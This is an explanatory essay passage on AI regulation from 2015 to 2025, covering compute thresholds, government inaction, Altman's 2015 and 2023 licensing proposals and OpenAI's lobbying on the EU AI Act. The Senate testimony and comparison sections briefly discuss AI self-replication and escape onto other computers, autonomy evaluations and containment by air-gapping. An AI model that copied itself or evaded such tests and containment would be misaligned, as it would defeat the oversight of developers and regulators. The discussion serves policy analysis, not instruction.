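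Their approach works less well for a program that has no particular application. A Go program in 2017 only played Go, so an official could ask whether that use was safe. ChatGPT will discuss a rash, a contract or computer code, and OpenAI cannot know in advance which a user will ask about. This is the main reason lawmakers went back to rules on models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The Act also generally requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are machines, which is close to Etzioni's second rule.

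A compute threshold only partly settles what to regulate. Companies can use it to determine whether the law applies to them, which they couldn't do with the term "advanced AI". But compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and the threshold doesn't give regulators a standard for what makes a model safe.

LeCun was still making the objection in 2023, when he said that regulating AI would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them (Gizmodo). But the United States had been licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft since the 1920s, so it already had an agency to regulate jet airliners when they arrived in the 1950s.

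### The cost of slowing down

Etzioni opposed slowing AI down because "nations like China will overtake us". Ford agreed that America could not risk falling behind. In *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (2017), Ryan Hagemann, then at the Niskanen Center, disputed Musk's claim that companies threaten to leave but rarely do. He argued that AI research is much easier to move than a factory, because a company can rent computers anywhere over the internet. This argument is stronger than Musk's Boeing example allowed for, though a law could still bind a company that moved its laboratory abroad and then wanted American customers.

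Hagemann asked readers to imagine SpaceX or Tesla facing a few more regulatory barriers. SpaceX is a poor example, because it needs a federal licence for its commercial launches from American soil and came to dominate the launch business anyway.

Congress never passed a law that held back AI developers, so nobody knows whether one would have ended the United States' lead. China has required security assessments of many public generative AI services since August 2023. Those rules are largely about content the government dislikes, so they are weak evidence that China would agree to a pause. But they show that a government can want to win the AI race and still make companies ask permission.

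Regulation that delayed AI would also delay its benefits. The Etzionis listed programs that detect cancer, programs that help aircraft avoid collisions, and a surgical robot that stitched intestine better than human surgeons and needed no help in 60 per cent of trials. None of these is close to superintelligence, so a rule limited to "advanced" AI, as in Musk's 2020 tweet, would probably not have covered them, but the oversight of "anything related to AI" that he wanted in 2019 would have.

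Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made this objection most forcefully in July 2017, when he said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. The strength of the objection depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. About 1.35 million people a year were dying on the world's roads, and 7.5 billion people were alive. Even on the generous assumption that AI would prevent all the road deaths and a pause would delay this by a year, the pause would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than roughly 1 in 5,600. The weakness in Musk's case is that nobody could tell whether a pause in 2017 would have cut the risk by that much, or at all.

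### Zuckerberg, Musk and the harm of alarm

Zuckerberg also thought the warnings themselves did harm. When a viewer mentioned Musk's fears during a Facebook Live session on 23 July 2017, he replied that he didn't understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible" (World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017)).

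Musk tweeted two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg posted about the promise of AI and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the post as a pointed reply.

On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with LeCun, another Facebook AI researcher and two executives, who tried to talk him out of his fears about AI. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to LeCun. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers for Tesla's self-driving project. This was consistent with his fears if he thought driving software was harmless and general intelligence was not, but Brooks and Calo later criticized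 the apparent inconsistency.

Musk and Zuckerberg offered little argument in their public remarks in July 2017. Musk's tweet was about Zuckerberg, not AI, and Zuckerberg didn't say why the scenarios were wrong. Zuckerberg was also more cautious about AI than he sounded. In the same broadcast he said people needed to be careful about what they built, and in April 2018 he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand".

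Others shared his complaint about the tone. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the MIT audience that the real worry was that people were stoking fear needlessly. Hagemann thought the country was near the peak of a "techno-panic" and that the fear would then fade, as it had with cars and the internet. It didn't, and by 2023 heads of AI companies had signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

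The alarm did not scare off investors. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 total. They were responding to a newer objection, that talk of extinction attracts money by making AI look powerful. They found no evidence for this and thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but their conclusion seems right for the industry as a whole.

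In OpenAI's case, alarm about AI probably sped up its development, although Zuckerberg had worried that alarm would slow it down. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might build, and the company then released ChatGPT, which set off the rush to build AI. In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta meant to build it.

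## Did any government act on the calls before 2023?

No government adopted Musk's or Altman's proposals before 2023. American and European officials wrote a good deal about AI between 2017 and 2022, but they did not require companies to get a licence to build a powerful system, or even to show one to a regulator. The rules they wrote or proposed mostly covered uses of AI.

The calls might still have influenced what governments did. The best evidence would be a government document that named either man, described the danger they feared or took up one of their requests, such as a new agency. Even that would prove little, because Bostrom's book was spreading the same fear at the same time.

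| Measure | What it did | Rules on developing advanced AI | Trace of Musk, Altman or their fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Asked for a law on liability for robots | None | A warning about human survival in the 2016 draft, cut before the vote |
| FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Would have created an advisory committee | None | Mentions AGI, but no catastrophic risk |
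| House of Lords report, April 2018 | Advised the UK government to rely on existing regulators | None | Superintelligence considered and set aside |
| National Security Commission on AI, August 2018 | Advised the US government on AI and defence | None | Its chair had publicly rejected Musk's view |
| US executive order, February 2019 | Told agencies to promote AI | None | None |
| US budget office guidance, November 2020 | Told agencies how to approach rules on uses of AI | None | General AI expressly excluded |
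| European Commission's proposed AI Act, April 2021 | Would have banned some uses and set duties for others | None | None |

### The European Parliament cuts a warning

The European Parliament came closest to adopting the leaders' fears about AI. In January 2015 its legal affairs committee set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and AI raise. The Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) warned, in terms similar to Altman's blog, that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people had not prepared for this, the draft said, they might lose control of their creation and the ability "to ensure the survival of the species". It also called for a European agency whose experts would monitor robotics and recommend rules, much like the agency Musk described to the governors a year later.

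The committee had removed the warning by January 2017. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) kept only a "possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Parliament adopted that wording on 16 February 2017 in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It also weakened the request for an agency, asking the European Commission only to consider one. Members added several assurances about not stifling innovation, including one that the rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development". Altman's safeguards could not have met that condition, because they were meant to change how companies developed AI.

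Some of the worry remained in the adopted text, which includes new demands that humans keep control of intelligent machines "at all times" and that governments pay for research into long-term risks. But Parliament proposed no way to enforce the demand for human control.

Musk's 2014 remarks or Altman's posts could have influenced the draft, but Musk's speech to the governors came too late. The draft names neither man. It cites Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Asimov's laws of robotics, including the "zeroth law" that Altman had borrowed, and notes that those laws cannot be converted into machine code. The idea of a creation that escapes its maker could easily have come from these older stories rather than from Altman's blog.

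Most of the resolution was about who should pay when a robot hurts someone. Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots, and the draft would have given investigators access to a robot's source code after an accident, whereas Altman had wanted outsiders to review code during development. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so Musk's hypothetical trading program would probably not have counted.

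Parliament passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, and the Commission could refuse its request if it gave reasons, as EUbusiness explained. The Commission did not create the agency. It proposed a directive on AI liability only in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

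### An advisory committee for Congress

Five months after Musk's speech to the governors, members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in Congress. It would have set up a committee of 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce. The House version, the U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), defines AGI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person in its cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. The committee would have advised on AGI as well as existing AI.

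This resembles Musk's first stage, in which the government learns before it makes rules. But the bill's list of more than 20 subjects for the committee, which included investment, retraining, bias, privacy and rural communities, left out accidents with very capable AI and loss of control over it. The closest subject was whether AI would outpace consumer protection laws. The committee could have recommended regulating private companies, as Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* (2017) pointed out, and a catch-all clause would have let it study anything else it thought appropriate.

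The committee would also have had little insight into what the laboratories were doing. The bill let it hold hearings and take testimony, but gave it no power to make a company attend or demonstrate a system. Industry would have had six of the 19 seats, and private donors could have paid up to half of the committee's costs, which would clearly have left it open to regulatory capture.

The sponsors presented the bill as help for the industry. *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, described the bill's aim as an "enabling environment" for AI development. Representative Pete Olson hoped it would help the government enable "growth and advancement", according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. If Musk's speech prompted the bill, its sponsors still emphasized promoting AI rather than the regulation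 he had called for.

The Senate version died after it was referred to a committee (LegiScan, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, 2017). The House version saw its last major action on 22 May 2018 (ProPublica, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*). Even if the president had signed the bill the day it was introduced, the bill's advisory committee would have had 540 days to report and the Secretary another 90 to make recommendations. Those would have been due to Congress in September 2019, seven months after OpenAI held back GPT-2, and Congress would still have had to write a law.

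Congress created an advisory committee on AI in a law that took effect in January 2021, and the Commerce Department named its first members in April 2022. The law also required the government's standards agency to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

### The White House and the race with China

The annual defence policy law of August 2018 created the National Security Commission on AI. Its 15 members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and executives from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said at a Paris conference in May 2018 that Musk was "exactly wrong" about AI.

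In its final report of March 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence complained that Americans had "not yet seriously grappled with" how profoundly AI would affect them (quoted in Rubenstein, *Federalism & Algorithms*). Musk might have agreed, but the commissioners mainly feared losing to China. They wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted only humans to be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

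Trump's White House had the same priorities. In June 2018, a month after Kratsios dismissed "imaginary beasts", his colleague Jim Kurose briefed advisers to the standards agency. His slides, *A perspective on Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), list removing regulatory barriers among the administration's priorities. The tasks they list for a new committee of senior research officials include coordinating research and finding data and computing power for it, but not watching for milestones on the way to general AI, which the Obama White House had recommended in 2016.

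Trump's executive order of 11 February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, directed agencies to prioritize AI research and give researchers access to government data. It also gave the Office of Management and Budget 180 days to issue guidance on regulating AI, but the guidance took 21 months.

The guidance, published in November 2020, told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard. It applied only to "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks. "Strong" or "general" AI, including systems that could improve their own abilities beyond human level, was "beyond the scope of this Memorandum". The officials had evidently heard of the danger Altman described but considered it theoretical.

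In October 2022, the US government restricted the development of advanced AI in China. The Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips there, using performance thresholds to decide which chips counted. Its reasons were China's military and its surveillance of its own people, and the rules did not limit how many chips American laboratories could buy.

### What the House of Lords heard

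The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence about two weeks before Musk met the governors. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee drew on 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. It concluded that "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should handle AI in their own fields. AI Business published an interview with the chair, Lord Clement-Jones, headlined *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward* (2018). ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported that a later review of AI in the British public sector also found no need for a new regulator.

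The committee's chapter on regulation cites neither Musk nor Altman, but the report does mention Toby Walsh, who had called Musk's warning alarmist. He and other witnesses complained that sensational stories drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from immediate ones. The members largely agreed, writing that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

In September 2017 the members also visited DeepMind and met Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Just over three weeks earlier, Suleyman had signed the letter urging the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. The note of the visit records a concern that governments would regulate AI prematurely and hinder research. The group discussed a quality mark for AI products as a possible first step towards an industry-led framework. DeepMind was trying to build a general-purpose learning machine, so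 it was the kind of developer Altman wanted to regulate.

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. British research centres, such as Bostrom's at Oxford, probably influenced this more than Musk did. But in July 2022 the government still proposed to leave AI to existing regulators.

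### The European Commission regulates uses

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, was by far the most ambitious of these measures. It classified AI systems by their intended use. Banned uses included the social scoring of citizens by governments. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring would need documentation, accuracy testing and human oversight before they went on sale. Users would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot. Most other systems would face no new duties. Companies that broke the most serious rules could be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

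The proposal was proactive, since companies would have to meet its requirements before selling a product. But their duties depended on the product's "intended purpose". Suppose a laboratory trained one model and sold it to three customers. An advertising firm that used it to write slogans would have no duties, a shop that used it to answer customers would have to tell them they were talking to a machine, and a recruitment company that used it to rank job applicants would have to meet the full list of requirements. The laboratory would have no duties if it trained a far more capable model the next year and kept it in-house.

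The proposal does not mention superintelligence or the two men. The Commission modelled it on European safety rules for products such as toys and lifts, and drew on its own consultations. Those rules suit products with a known use, so member states had to add provisions on general-purpose AI during the negotiations. They agreed on their version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

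### Why nobody regulated the builders

Most of these documents put general AI too far in the future to matter. The Lords wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards it, citing a written submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The budget office called it theoretical, and the European Parliament changed "a few decades" to "the long-term". This forecast explains why officials rarely discussed the danger, but it can't be the whole reason they did nothing. Altman also thought superhuman machine intelligence was decades away but wanted rules anyway, and the British government acknowledged the risk in 2021 but still proposed none.

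The lack of a suitable agency limited the White House more than legislators. An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them, but cannot add to them. The FDA could review a program that read X-rays, but no agency could have inspected OpenAI's training runs. The 2020 guidance called for agencies to publish plans setting out their authority over AI. These plans would have exposed the gap, but most agencies had not published one by the end of 2022. Rubenstein quotes a congressional researcher's 2025 finding that no federal law had created broad powers to regulate AI development or use.

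The Lords had a good precedent in Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which opened in 1991 and licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Parliament created it after a committee under Mary Warnock had examined the ethics while the technology was still developing, and no disaster had prompted it. This makes it a better example of proactive regulation than the FAA, which Musk preferred to cite. A British minister mentioned it to the Lords as a model for a new centre on data ethics, but added that the centre would not be a regulator.

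Warnock's committee also gave Parliament a specific rule to enact, that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An inspector can check that limit, and no one had an equivalent for AI. The Lords reported that some witnesses wanted immediate regulation but that few "gave any clear sense" of what it should be. Musk had no draft rule, and a court could not have applied Altman's "certain checkpoint". Microsoft, by contrast, helped write a bill on facial recognition in Washington State, and a law followed within about a year.

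Governments could fairly plead ignorance about AI for not writing safety rules in 2017, but that does not excuse their failure to require companies to report on their work. A short bill could have required any company spending more than $20 million a year on AI research to show officials its most capable systems every six months. It would have covered both OpenAI, which spent about $30 million in 2017, and DeepMind, which spent more than $400 million, without having to define AGI or a dangerous model. Neither Musk nor Altman seems to have proposed such a bill to any legislature, although both had asked for this kind of government insight into AI.

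From 2018 onwards, American officials most often cited competition with China as their reason for not regulating AI. In Britain, one witness told the Lords that AI needed no regulation because it was a "competitive race". Competition is a stronger argument against a pause than against a reporting duty, which a large laboratory could have met with a few days' work. It also cannot explain earlier decisions, since the Obama White House declined to act on superintelligence in 2016 mainly because it considered the danger remote.

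In Europe, foreign competition was an argument for regulation. The European Parliament wanted EU rules partly so that European companies would not have to follow standards set by other countries. The Lords thought Britain should steer other countries away from an AI arms race, and they asked the government to hold a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. The government held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

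## How do Altman's 2023 proposals compare with those of 2015?

Altman asked for a new federal agency in both years. In 2015 he wanted it to monitor the developers of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) and impose safeguards on them. By May 2023 he wanted it to decide who could build the most powerful systems. He had also dropped the strictest technical safeguards he had proposed and added an exemption for less capable AI. By then he headed a company that the agency would regulate.

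### Three requests to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified for almost three hours before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised the AI industry's methods. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

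Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told the witnesses to imagine being "queen or king for a day" and to name two or three reforms in plain English. He gave three:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away and would make sure that developers met safety standards.
2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
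3. Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied.

The power to withdraw a licence first came up in a question from Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He proposed an agency that could issue and revoke AI licences, and Altman agreed.

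Altman was more cautious in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), his statement for the hearing, he suggested "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much weaker, since a company only has to tell the government what it is doing. Durbin later asked him in writing which regulations he supported. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), dated 22 June, Altman backed registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. He compared licensing AI with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But his answer to Durbin mentioned neither a new agency nor the power to withdraw a licence.

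### Where the licence would begin

Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman to define which models would need a licence, which his 2015 post had not done. Altman said the easiest criterion would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He said he would prefer to list capabilities and require a licence for any model that had them.

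Compute thresholds and capability lists both have problems. Suppose a law set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and developers halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years they could match a model at the threshold with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and would need no licence unless regulators had lowered the threshold. A list of capabilities avoids this, but a company cannot test a model it has not yet trained. Altman wanted the licence to cover both development and release, so a law would probably need a compute threshold for training and a capability test for release.

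Ossoff asked for examples of such capabilities. Altman, who would have preferred to answer later, suggested the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to persuade people or manipulate their beliefs. The persuasion example fits badly with the rest of his testimony. He had already told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what current models could do. Yet he had also told Josh Hawley of Missouri that the ability of "these models to manipulate, to persuade" was among his greatest concerns. By his own account, a threshold based on persuasion might already have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time.

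### How the senators received him

Nobody in government seems to have responded publicly to Altman's blog posts in 2015. In 2023, thirteen senators questioned him at a hearing, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, called the hearing "historic" and could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* reported that lawmakers "seemed charmed".

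Much of the difference is due to ChatGPT. The senators and their staff had used it, and several brought examples to the hearing. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the subcommittee's chair, opened with an AI-generated recording of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and it sent voters to an invented address. Many of the senators also regretted how Congress had handled social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" then and now had to act on AI before the risks became real.

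However, most of the senators were worried about elections, children, jobs and copyright, which Altman's proposed licence was not meant to address. The misunderstanding was clearest when Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

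Altman answered about jobs, was optimistic about them, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then remarked that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, the subject of the sentence Blumenthal had quoted. Near the end, he did say that they should also spend time on the risks of more capable systems, which might be "not super far" away.

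Others doubted an agency would work. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he preferred to let people harmed by the companies sue them. Altman, apparently surprised, asked whether people couldn't do that already. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

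Montgomery did not want a dedicated AI agency. She repeated IBM's 2020 position that rules should apply to uses of AI, to Graham's evident disbelief. Marcus wanted more than Altman did, including a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's, before a company released an AI system to about 100 million people. By most estimates ChatGPT had already reached that number, so Marcus's rule, unlike Altman's, would have applied to OpenAI's existing business.

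Congress did not create the agency.

### A plan for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. The post defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". In 2015 Altman had guessed that superhuman machine intelligence was decades away. The post called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because the risk might be existential, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive".

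Altman's 2023 proposals began with coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year.

If the best systems would otherwise improve tenfold a year on some agreed measure, a limit of fourfold a year would mean that a thousandfold improvement took about five years instead of three. Governments would gain about two years to prepare, but only if every leading developer complied and someone could measure the improvement. OpenAI did not propose a rate or a measure.

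A yearly limit is a surprising idea after Altman's testimony. When Hawley asked him about the six-month pause that Musk and others had called for in their open letter, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he disliked a pause of fixed length, because nobody had worked out what would happen when it ended, and he preferred tests that a model had to pass. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) questioned how much OpenAI believed in a slowdown when it had rejected the pause. The positions are compatible, since a yearly limit would be a standing rule and the pause a single interruption, but Altman endorsed a slowdown only in a form that nobody could yet carry out.

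The next part of the plan was an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power, would come under this authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them and under what security. OpenAI suggested starting with voluntary commitments by companies, followed by national rules. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave each country to decide other matters, such as what an AI may say.

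In 2015, Altman thought that a few hundred people with laptops might be able to build such an AI, which would have left an inspector with nothing to look for. By 2023 the leading companies were training their models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Ten thousand chips drawing 700 watts each use 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes. OpenAI therefore thought that tracking computing power and energy might make the authority practical. When Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad, Altman said the United States could set standards that other countries would need to join, because the supply of chips was limited and the country had power over the companies involved.

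The nuclear precedent also shows that an international authority can report a determined government without being able to stop it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The Algorithmic Bridge made the more basic objection that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, is hypothetical, so nobody can know whether rules modeled on one will fit the other. This objection is weaker against tracking chips, which already exist, than against designing rules for superintelligence.

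The last part was a technical method of making a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open research question.

OpenAI also explained that it did not propose stopping superintelligence altogether because doing so would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. Altman had told Musk much the same in May 2015.

### What stayed, what was new and what disappeared

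The table sets Altman's second blog post of 2015 beside what he and OpenAI proposed in May and June 2023.

| | 2015 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of regulation | Development of SMI | Future systems approaching AGI, and superintelligence | Much the same |
| Trigger | "A certain checkpoint" | A level of capability or an amount of computation | New |
| Agency | A new US agency | A new US agency | Same |
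| Permission to build | None needed | A licence, which the agency could withdraw | New |
| Inspection | Worldwide search for hidden projects; companies periodically show what their systems can do | Independent audits, international inspectors, tracking of computing power and energy | Stronger |
| Safeguards | Air-gapped computers, human approval of each self-improvement, outside code review | Tests for dangerous capabilities, security standards | Air gaps and step-by-step approval dropped |
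| Operating rules for the first SMI | No harm to humanity; detect other SMI; no other effect on the world | None | Dropped |
| International reach | Every government passes similar rules | An international authority like the IAEA | Stronger |
| Research funding | "Lots of funding" for groups that comply | Not among his requests at the hearing or in the post | Dropped |
| Smaller firms | No exemption, but "minimal drag on innovation" | No licences or audits below the threshold | New |

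The licence repaired the largest hole in the 2015 scheme, because regulators who saw an alarming system could now refuse permission or withdraw it.

The tests were also an improvement on code review, because they measure what the system does. OpenAI already had some experience with such tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, made a preliminary evaluation of how well the model could act on its own. But a model that fails to copy itself in a test may still manage it later with better tools or a cleverer prompt.

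The 2015 safeguards were meant to contain a dangerous program. By 2023 Altman thought people should start using AI early, while it was still weak. He told Chris Coons of Delaware that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. OpenAI released each model gradually, saw what went wrong and made corrections. It offered its most capable models only through its own services, which let it monitor how customers used them.

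Gradual release supplied the plan for release that the 2015 post had lacked. But it depends on early mistakes being small, which fits badly with Altman's 2015 warning about sudden progress. It would not help if a system became dangerous during training. The air gap might have helped, at least for a while, and nothing in his 2023 proposals specifically replaced it. The nearest substitute is a regulator's power to set security standards, which could include isolation.

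Altman probably dropped his three operating rules for the first SMI because nobody had learned how to implement them. Forbidding a machine to affect the world would also have been an odd request from a company that sold access to its models. Altman instead spoke of giving models values that society as a whole would choose. Such values matter for a chatbot with millions of users, but they do much less than the 2015 rules to limit what a superhuman machine may do.

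He also stopped asking for public research money, at least in the hearing and OpenAI's post. Another witness, Marcus, included research on AI safety among his three reforms. Altman's submitted testimony mentions "incentives for full compliance", which may come from the 2015 idea of funding groups that followed the rules, but he did not say what the incentives would be.

His view of foreign competition changed too. In 2015 he thought a little regulation was unlikely to cancel America's "huge head start". When Welch asked him in 2023 about the dangers of an agency, he first said it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else" progressed faster, though he still wanted the agency. Two years later he was more worried about delay, and Fortune (2025) reported him stressing to another Senate committee that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down.

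### A licence for his own company

By 2023 Altman ran OpenAI, which would have been among the first companies to need a licence. GeekWire (2023) noted the contrast with earlier technology leaders and reported his view that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. He told Booker that having so few companies brought both benefits and dangers, one benefit being that regulators would have fewer to watch.

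Altman's history is some evidence that he sincerely wanted regulation in 2023. He had called for a regulator in 2015, before he had a laboratory to protect, and The Algorithmic Bridge, though critical of the plan, concluded from his posts that year that he was sincere. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. But he could have been sincere about the danger and still proposed badly designed rules, and his interests could have affected the details even if he was honest about the aim.

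The details suited OpenAI, which was already doing much of what a licence might require. According to Altman's written answers to the senators, it sent models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones to an internal safety board, and it spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. Such a licensing rule would have added a significant new check, an outside body that could refuse approval, but OpenAI would have faced fewer new costs than a rival starting from nothing. Marcus warned the senators of regulatory capture, in which rules could become so burdensome that only big companies could comply.

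The exemption partly addresses that worry. Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a burden his company could handle might be too much for a small one. Under his plan, a start-up would need a licence to try to overtake OpenAI but not to build a modest model.

The exemption also suited OpenAI because it covered everything the company sold in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying strict standards to technology far below the threshold would "water down" the focus on superintelligence. This is a good argument, since an agency with limited staff should spend its time on the worst dangers. But the exemption meant that Altman was asking for strict rules on systems that did not exist yet and fairly light ones on his current products,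 which lawmakers in Europe were then deciding how to regulate.

### The European Union

On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI published its plan, Altman spoke to reporters in London about the European Union's AI Act. The original proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. The previous month, lawmakers had added rules for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023)). Altman said that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply (Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023)). Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes him more fully, saying that the company would try but that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

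Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that legislators would not let themselves be "blackmailed", according to The Decoder (2023). Within two days Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. The Decoder argued that he had only stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a law has to leave, and that OpenAI would never have surrendered such a large market to Google. That is probably right about his intentions, but a company that says it may leave puts pressure on legislators whether or not it means to go.

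A month later TIME published evidence that OpenAI had been trying to soften the law well before Altman's tour. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Perrigo drew on documents that the magazine had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", the category with the heaviest duties. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with several requests:

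- The Act should not treat systems such as GPT-3 as high risk by default. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have put a system in the high-risk category if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought that the Act's rules on labelling were enough.
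- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high risk.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The European Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Companies that built foundation models had fewer duties, including assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported making these models a separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. It is hard to say how much OpenAI's white paper contributed, because Microsoft and Google, which had far more experience in Brussels, had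 lobbied for similar changes.
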